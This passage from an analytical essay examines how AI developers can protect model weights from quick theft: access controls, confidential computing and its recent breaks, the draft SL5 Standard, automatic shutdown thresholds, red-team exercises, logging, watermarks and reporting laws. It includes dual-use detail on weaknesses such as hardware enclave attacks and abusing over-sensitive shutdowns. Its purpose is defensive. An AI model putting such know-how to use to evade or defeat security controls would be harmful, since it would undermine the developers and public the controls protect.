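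The main drawback of requiring a second person's approval is the time staff spend requesting and granting it. The control fails if the second person approves everything out of habit or is working with the thief. The rule, as Anthropic describes it, also covers employees, but an inference server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, so an intruder who takes over the server may never need anyone's approval. This gap matters more than the other weaknesses when the intruder is a hit-and-run group.

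### Approved software and signed changes

A computer with an approved-software list runs only the programs on that list. Anthropic uses such lists on employees' devices, and says that together with its monitoring software they block less sophisticated malware. The lists would probably have stopped some of Icefog's emailed backdoors. They do much less against an intruder who uses programs the company already trusts. In the ransomware case that Mandiant investigated, the thieves took terabytes of data with ordinary file-synchronisation software. The intruders at Bit9 instead used the company's own signing system to make their malware count as trusted.

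The lists are also awkward for AI researchers, who write and run new code all day. A strict list is easier to maintain on an inference server, which should run the same few programs for weeks.

Signing code changes protects the software itself. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to its most sensitive code, extra reviews for some changes, and a named team responsible for critical parts. This should make it harder for intruders to alter the software, as Bybit's thieves did to the wallet software two days before the robbery. But a signature proves only that somebody used a particular key, so a dishonest key owner could still sign a harmful change, and a reviewer could approve one without understanding it.

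Anthropic says its controls on changes have not significantly slowed its engineers. To save time, it has Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that someone could write code specifically to mislead an AI reviewer.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting stored weights makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key. Encryption takes little computing power, but the developer has to protect the keys from theft and loss. Once a server decrypts the weights to run the model, an intruder who controls that server can read them from its memory.

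Confidential computing uses hardware designed to keep data encrypted or isolated even while the machine is processing it. When a server starts, its chip records which software the server has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. A separate system checks this signed record, called an attestation, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the server is genuine and running approved software. The server then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that its own operating system can't read.

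If confidential inference works, a stolen administrator account will no longer be enough to copy the weights from an inference server. Anthropic lists weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and risks. Anthropic said it was still researching and building the technology. One author's guess, in the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, is that there is about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

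In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the newest versions of this protected area, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Two similar attacks that year had worked only on older memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the attacker needs physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system and that the attack takes three minutes.

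The manufacturers did not dispute the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeated that its product was not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

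Customers buy this protection partly so that they don't have to trust the people who run the data centre, and the attack undermines that. But the attacker has to attach equipment to a server, which can't be done over the internet. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a proper fix would require changes inside the processor, and that machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack this way. The attack therefore matters most if a group has bribed a technician, who might need only a few minutes alone with a machine.

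Guards can't stop every attack on this hardware, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered a root secret behind the attestation keys in AMD's Milan generation of server chips. A developer that relies on confidential computing therefore still needs the other controls and has to know which generation of chip each server uses.

### The SL5 Standard

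The *SL5 Standard* is an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical work involves about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 and call it a preliminary draft. They thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but say this doesn't mean the people thanked endorse all of it.

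The document is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds settings and guidance for a particular purpose. This one covers 43 controls in 10 families. Eleven cover protecting systems and communications, and 14 cover buying equipment and managing suppliers. The overlay is deliberately incomplete, and a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. In its draft overlay for predictive AI systems, NIST (2026) assumes only a moderate impact if security fails.

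Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, because they want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A company can install new software in months, but chip makers have to design security features before they make the chip, and constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff also take a long time. The table gives the main requirements and their likely effect on a brief intrusion from outside.

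| Area | Main requirements | Likely effect on a brief outside intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights in separate "Weight Enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing data | Removes the ordinary remote route |
| Facilities | Shielded rooms, double-door entrances, and guards who respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes | Makes a quick physical visit much harder |
| Hardware | AI chips that protect the weights from the computer they are attached to | Makes a stolen administrator account much less useful |
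| Workforce | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two people for important operations | Makes one bribe or stolen login less useful |
| Suppliers | Inspections, testing and security terms that also bind subcontractors | Helps only if done before the equipment is in use |

An intruder who got into an employee's ordinary laptop would have no network path to the weights, and one who reached the wider SL5 network would still be outside the enclaves. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may enter and run new code directly, so an intruder with a stolen login could not start a program to copy the weights. The intruders would probably need an accomplice on site, which would make the operation riskier and slower to prepare.

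The standard also adds a physical risk. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and any transfer too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. A group that knew the delivery schedule could try to steal a disk, though it would still need the key to decrypt it.

The standard would do little for a model that the public uses, because the network it describes supports development, training and internal use, and has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate AI research, companies will get more value from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. They may be right, but until then a company that sells access to a model must keep copies of it where the standard does not protect them.

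Some of the required hardware doesn't exist yet. The standard requires the AI chip to control its own protected memory, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this depends on protection in the server's main processor, the kind that *TEE.fail* broke. An intruder could also get data out by combining several approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that experts have verified as a whole. They aren't sure that either would work for normal training and research.

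It is also unclear who would check a company's claim to have reached SL5. The draft lets the company's own security chief certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

### Insiders and suppliers

A recruited insider can give a group access as well as information. A researcher has a login, a technician has physical access to the servers, and a cleaner may be able to enter the facility. Controls against outsiders don't automatically stop these people, because their jobs require access.

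The *SL5 Standard* assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. Only staff at the top level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one top-level staff member must also help approve any operation on the weights. A group that had recruited one person would have to recruit or deceive a second, and at least one of the two would have been through the strictest vetting.

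Screening is slow compared with how quickly a hired group can act. Even at the top level, routine rescreening happens every 13 months, so someone who took a bribe soon after a check could go more than a year before the next one. Continuous monitoring might catch the person sooner, but according to the draft, laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit it, and a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can. Two-person rules are more useful against a quick theft because they don't depend on identifying who is dishonest.

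Intruders could also get in through suppliers, by using a maintenance firm's login or tampering with equipment before it is delivered. Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors and scans outside software for known problems. The standard goes further and calls for checks on suppliers' own suppliers. It also requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This approach is hard to apply to AI chips because only a few companies make them, so the standard relies more on testing a sample before accepting delivery, which could miss a few altered chips in a large order.

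### The cost to productivity

The most serious objection to strict security is that it would slow a company down while its rivals carried on. Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, accepted much of this in the 2025 talk. US security clearances take too long for AI companies, and many of their technical staff aren't American citizens. Dividing research into strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Persuading top engineers to move to a remote data centre would also be extremely hard.

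In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, replies that a developer can prepare strict security without using it immediately. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that it doesn't slow AI progress by itself. The Task Force shares this aim and wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. IST, which hosts the Task Force, gives the aim as three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

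This answers the worry about daily work well, but it is weaker against the threat of a quick theft. Six months is much longer than the days a hit-and-run group needs. It is also several times longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead, according to Epoch AI. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model before activating SL5 would mostly be protecting later models. Nevo partly addresses this by proposing small secure facilities that could take in a model if its developer found after training that it was critical to protect. These facilities would run models but not train new ones, so the government could build them first.

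Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government support. Companies may also be reluctant to pay for security that their competitors skip, since they would bear only part of the harm from a theft.

The standard's solution is to apply the strictest rules only in enclaves where people work directly with the weights. Researchers outside the enclaves could still try out new code quickly, and AI systems could run experiments there on confined machines. This seems better than applying the same rules to everyone. But it would be hard on people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and would have to get their code tested and signed before running it. Training across several sites might also become impossible.

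These objections apply much less to the simpler controls. Removing forgotten copies, making access expire and requiring a second approval don't force anyone to relocate or get a clearance. They also need no new hardware, so a developer could have them working long before 2028.

### How secure developers are now

Public estimates of developers' actual security are few and informal. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal impression from working with the companies, since none of them publishes its level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a July 2025 policy paper, states flatly that no company met SL3. Developers have had more than a year to improve since then.

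The two estimates are compatible with each other and with Dean's forecast, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024. But the three aren't independent, because people who work on AI security read the same reports and talk to each other. Thiergart and Nevo also argue for large new security programmes, so they have some reason to stress the gap. There is much less doubt about the top of the scale. IST writes that the best current practice falls short of SL5, and Nevo writes that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against the most capable states.

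## Automatic response and what remains after a theft

A well-prepared group will probably get past the barriers sometimes. It could then copy a one-terabyte file over a 100-gigabit link in 80 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read an alert, phone a manager and get permission to act. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand what its software may do without human approval.

### Responses approved in advance

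Cutting all outbound traffic is the most complete response because it works whatever account or program the intruder is using, but it also cuts off customers. To limit the disruption, a developer could immediately close staff connections, backups and transfers between sites, while still sending answers to customers under a tight cap on data volume.

Isolating servers means taking suspect machines off the network while the others keep working. This is less disruptive, but somebody has to know which machines the intruder controls. If a thief is taking a small slice from each of 10,000 servers, isolating 100 of them protects only 1% of the file. Staff should leave an isolated server switched on, because some malware exists only in memory and investigators lose it when the power goes off.

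Revoking credentials works better after cutting the traffic than in place of it, because revocation stops intruders from logging in again but may not interrupt a transfer that is already running. Mandiant reports that attackers collect session cookies and long-lived tokens, which keep a program logged in without a password, so the developer has to cancel those as well as change passwords. The BRICKSTORM backdoor also routinely survived standard clean-up and restarts.

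A shutdown should be easy to start and hard to lift, because a needless one interrupts service for some minutes, while lifting a justified one too early could let the model be stolen. It seems reasonable to let the software, or any security engineer on duty, start a shutdown alone, and to require two people to lift it once they have checked where the data was going. At least one of them should come from outside the team under pressure to restore the service.

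The shutdown controls also need their own login system. Otherwise an intruder with an ordinary administrator account could switch them off, and a shutdown that disables the company's logins could lock out the people who have to reverse it. In rented data centres, the developer and the cloud company have to agree in advance on who can cut the connection.

### False alarms

A detector that tests the traffic every minute, or 1,440 times a day, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If each one took the service offline for half an hour, customers would lose about 43 minutes of service a day. If one real theft a year also set off the detector, only one alarm in 527 would be genuine.

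Lowering the false-positive rate may be difficult because, as Brown and colleagues point out, the workload of inference servers varies a lot from moment to moment. A sudden surge may only mean that many customers have asked for long answers.

An easier fix is to wait for a second signal before taking drastic action. The table assumes two detectors, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate per minute.

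| Condition for a shutdown | False shutdowns |
|---|---|
| One detector fires | 1.4 a day |
| The second also fires within ten minutes, independently | One in about 70 days |
| Both fire in the same minute, independently | One in about 23 months |
| The second fires within ten minutes, but a tenth of the first detector's false alarms also set it off | About one a week |

The last row describes the realistic danger. Two detectors that measure traffic will both fire when the developer launches a popular model. It's better to pair a traffic detector with one that uses a different kind of evidence, such as an account reading the weights without an approved request or somebody trying a decoy password.

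Requiring two signals also means missing more thefts. If each detector independently catches 90% of them, both together catch only 81%. A single signal should therefore still trigger a response, as long as that response disrupts service only slightly. Suppose a thief is sending 72 GB, roughly the size of a one-terabyte model after 14× compression, at 1 gigabit per second. The transfer would take just under ten minutes. If software cuts the rate to a tenth after two minutes, the rest takes another 76 minutes, long enough for an engineer to wake up and investigate. If the engineer clears each false alarm in ten minutes, false alarms slow service for a total of 14 minutes a day. A second signal would then start the shutdown.

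Attackers can also exploit an over-sensitive shutdown. Anyone who can imitate the signs of a theft can take the service offline, which would suit an extortionist or a hostile rival. A thief might set off alarms repeatedly until tired staff raise the threshold or start clearing alarms out of habit. Recovery is also risky, because people rushing to restore service grant temporary security exceptions and copy weights to new machines.

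The developer can make this harder by basing full shutdowns mainly on events that only someone inside the network could cause. An outsider can send a flood of strange requests but can't make a server read its weights file at an odd hour. The developer should also require two people to approve loosening a threshold, and should investigate any unexplained run of false alarms.

### Exercises with a clock

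A developer can test these defenses by hiring people to attack them. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, commit to frequent red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The chapter's definition of an outside threat closely matches RAND's OC3 team, but under it the attackers start with no access to the company. Testers who follow it may spend most of their time searching, which a hit-and-run group would have finished before the attack.

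For this threat model, testers should get an accurate map of where the weights are, a working login like one a bribed contractor might sell, and perhaps 48 hours. They can steal a dummy file of random data that is as large as the real weights and protected by the same controls, and send it to a machine the developer owns. Few defenders should know the date, and some exercises should start at night or on a holiday.

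The developer should score each test by how much data left before containment, as a share of the smallest useful copy of the model. If a thief could compress a one-terabyte model to 72 GB, testers who get 60 GB out have moved enough data for 83% of the compressed copy, even though 60 GB is only 6% of the original file. The developer should also record how long it took to restore the service, since staff who dread the recovery will hesitate to start a shutdown.

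A few successful exercises are weak evidence that a developer can stop a theft. A developer that stops the testers in all five exercises could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting that figure below 10% would take 29 successes in a row, and few companies will run that many full exercises. Developers could, however, test the final transfer automatically every week. These tests would not cover the earlier steps, but they would soon show whether the traffic stops.

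Lawyers tend to recommend a tabletop exercise, a milder option in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), an article about a coming US reporting rule, suggests holding one, ideally under an outside lawyer so that the discussion stays confidential. The exercise is a good way to find out whether staff know who may shut the service down, but it can't measure how many gigabytes would leave before the shutdown.

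### Working out what left

After a real intrusion, the developer's most urgent question is whether the thief has a full copy. The most useful records are simple logs of how many bytes each server sent and to which address, which accounts read the weights, and which machines requested the decryption key. Even if investigators can't reconstruct what the intruder did, they may be able to set an upper limit on how much data left over the network. A model with a trillion weights needs about 144 GB even at 1.15 bits per weight. If all the network exits together sent 40 GB during the intrusion, a full copy can't have left over the network at that level of compression.

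This reasoning works best for an unreleased model, because a busy public service sends out more than 144 GB in normal operation. It also depends on a complete list of network exits, and it can't rule out someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

A partial theft needs a response too, because the thief can come back for the rest of the file. Shuffling the weights on the remaining servers might at least slow the thief down.

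None of this is possible if the logs are gone. A company that keeps logs for the usual 90 days and discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion on day 400 would have no record of the first ten months, including how the intruder got in. A brief theft can be even harder to investigate. If a group spends two days inside in January, there may be no record left by May, and the developer may not learn of the theft until a copy turns up a year later.

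Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer and sending those from network devices and virtualisation software to central storage. Routers and similar devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators often find almost nothing on them. Central storage also protects the records from an intruder who deletes logs on the machines they control, provided that the login for those machines doesn't also give access to the central storage.

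Three to five years seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs from the machines that hold weights. The storage is cheap. If 10,000 servers each write a 100-byte traffic record every minute, they produce about half a terabyte a year, which is less than one copy of the model. Signatories of the European code have to keep the documentation they gather about known incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't oblige them to keep the raw logs of an intrusion that nobody has noticed yet.

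### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner identify a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested three defences and recommend this one most, calling it "both effective and cheap". Their 128-bit mark records the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. If every server's copy has its own mark, the owner can tell which machine a recovered copy came from, even after the logs have expired.

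The researchers add check bits, so that they can repair errors later, and spread all the bits across randomly chosen weights in one layer. Each weight moves by a tiny amount:

γ = 6σ / √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights that carry the mark. If R is a million, each marked weight moves by 0.6% of the standard deviation. No single change stands out, but someone who knows where to look can combine all the changes to read the bits. To help the mark survive retraining, the researchers calculate which way training on a batch of text would push the layer, and place the mark at right angles to that direction. The whole process takes a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip once the weights are in memory.

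They then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong, and the check bits repaired those errors, so all 128 bits of the payload survived. That is plausible if the layer held only the payload and its 64 check bits, because 3% of 192 bits is about six errors and a code of this kind can repair seven. A full-length block of 511 bits could contain 15 errors at that rate, too many to repair reliably.

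The evidence for "cheap" is good, but "effective" is harder to accept because the test covered only one layer and very light retraining. Brown and colleagues expect a thief to compress the weights severely and then retrain the model on 50 million to a billion tokens, between 40 and 800 times as many as in the test. They did not test the watermark under those conditions, and they say they did not test deliberate removal.

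*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) covers two attacks on the mark itself. In forging, someone invents a false mark to claim ownership, and in overwriting, someone adds a new mark on top of the old one. To counter forging, its method derives the mark from a secret key through a one-way calculation, so that an impostor can't pick a convenient mark and work backwards to a key. This matters mostly in court, where both sides might claim the same model.

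A watermark also helps only if the thief takes a marked copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which gives each licensee of a model a different mark, assumes that the original weights stay secret and that the developer distributes only marked copies. Those assumptions are reasonable when a licensee leaks the model, but in a break-in the thief may reach the original weights, so a developer needs to mark its master copy and backups as well.

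Getting hold of the suspect weights is harder. The same paper suggests a court order or a purchase on the grey market, but neither is much use against a state that runs the model in its own data centre. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) avoids this problem for mixture-of-experts models by hiding a mark in them that affects the text they produce. The owner runs suspect text through its own marked copy and looks for the statistical trace, without needing the thief's copy. This could expose a thief who offers the model to the public, but the thief can weaken such marks by editing the weights. When *OpenMarkX* (2025) blended marked weights with other weights in equal parts, the detection score fell to 0.79 for an older method and 0.87 for the paper's own method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

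Watermarks are therefore most promising against a contractor who sells copies of the model or an activist who publishes it. They can support legal action against a company that uses the model or a host that stores it, if it is in a country whose courts cooperate. But a watermark identifies the copy, not who stole it, and a public lawsuit could reassure other buyers that the stolen model is genuine.

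### Whom the developer has to tell

The laws that name weight theft are surprisingly weak on a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Rule | Does theft count before anyone is hurt? | Deadline for the first report | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code of practice | Yes, including reasonable suspicion | 5 days | In use, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
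| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Proposed US rule under CIRCIA | Possibly, if the developer is covered | 72 hours | Not final |

The European code is the broadest. Its definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer, so a developer may have to report an intruder who never got the weights out. The first report must include the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm. A company that hasn't signed the code might therefore argue that a theft with no known harm falls outside the Act's definition.

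SB 53 covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same condition. The Senate's earlier text also counted theft of the weights as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would probably have covered a stolen model that could help build weapons. The rewritten law requires faster reporting than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, but this doesn't apply to thefts that cause no death or injury.

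Legislators may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every scare, or to avoid publicizing weaknesses. The second reason is less convincing because both laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, may fill part of the gap. Its implementing rule went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to apply from early 2027. The law's 16 sectors include information technology, and a substantial loss of confidentiality would count as an incident. Weight theft seems to qualify, but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* cautions that the government has not settled which companies the rule will cover. Until the rule takes effect, general rules may apply. Public companies must disclose a cyber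 incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and cleared defence contractors must report one to the Department of War within 72 hours.

All these deadlines start when the company learns or decides something, so a theft that nobody notices doesn't trigger them. A developer that hasn't signed a code of practice, isn't publicly traded and has no defence contract may currently be free not to disclose a theft it knows about.

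A developer still has good reasons to disclose a theft. A group that has robbed one developer has the tools and the client to try another, and a warning lets other companies look for the same stolen logins and malware. The warning should come within hours, because such clues can go out of date quickly, as Icefog's short-lived servers show. A government may also be able to identify the client, which the developer usually can't do.

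### Preparing for misuse

Since nobody can take back stolen weights, the developer should plan as if the thief will use them without safeguards. Its one advantage is that it still has the model and knows it better than anyone. It can run a version without safeguards to see which flaws the model finds in widely used software, and get the most dangerous ones fixed before the thief finds them. If the model could help with biological weapons, the developer can warn health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order.

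A thief can also use the stolen copy to look for ways past the safeguards on the developer's own service. Monitoring that runs outside the model therefore becomes more important after a theft, and the developer may want to retire the stolen version early.

Much of this work would soon be necessary anyway, because open-weight models tend to catch up within months. After a theft, defenders have to do it sooner and without warning. A developer that has already tested the model's most dangerous abilities, and knows whom to call about each, can start on the first day.
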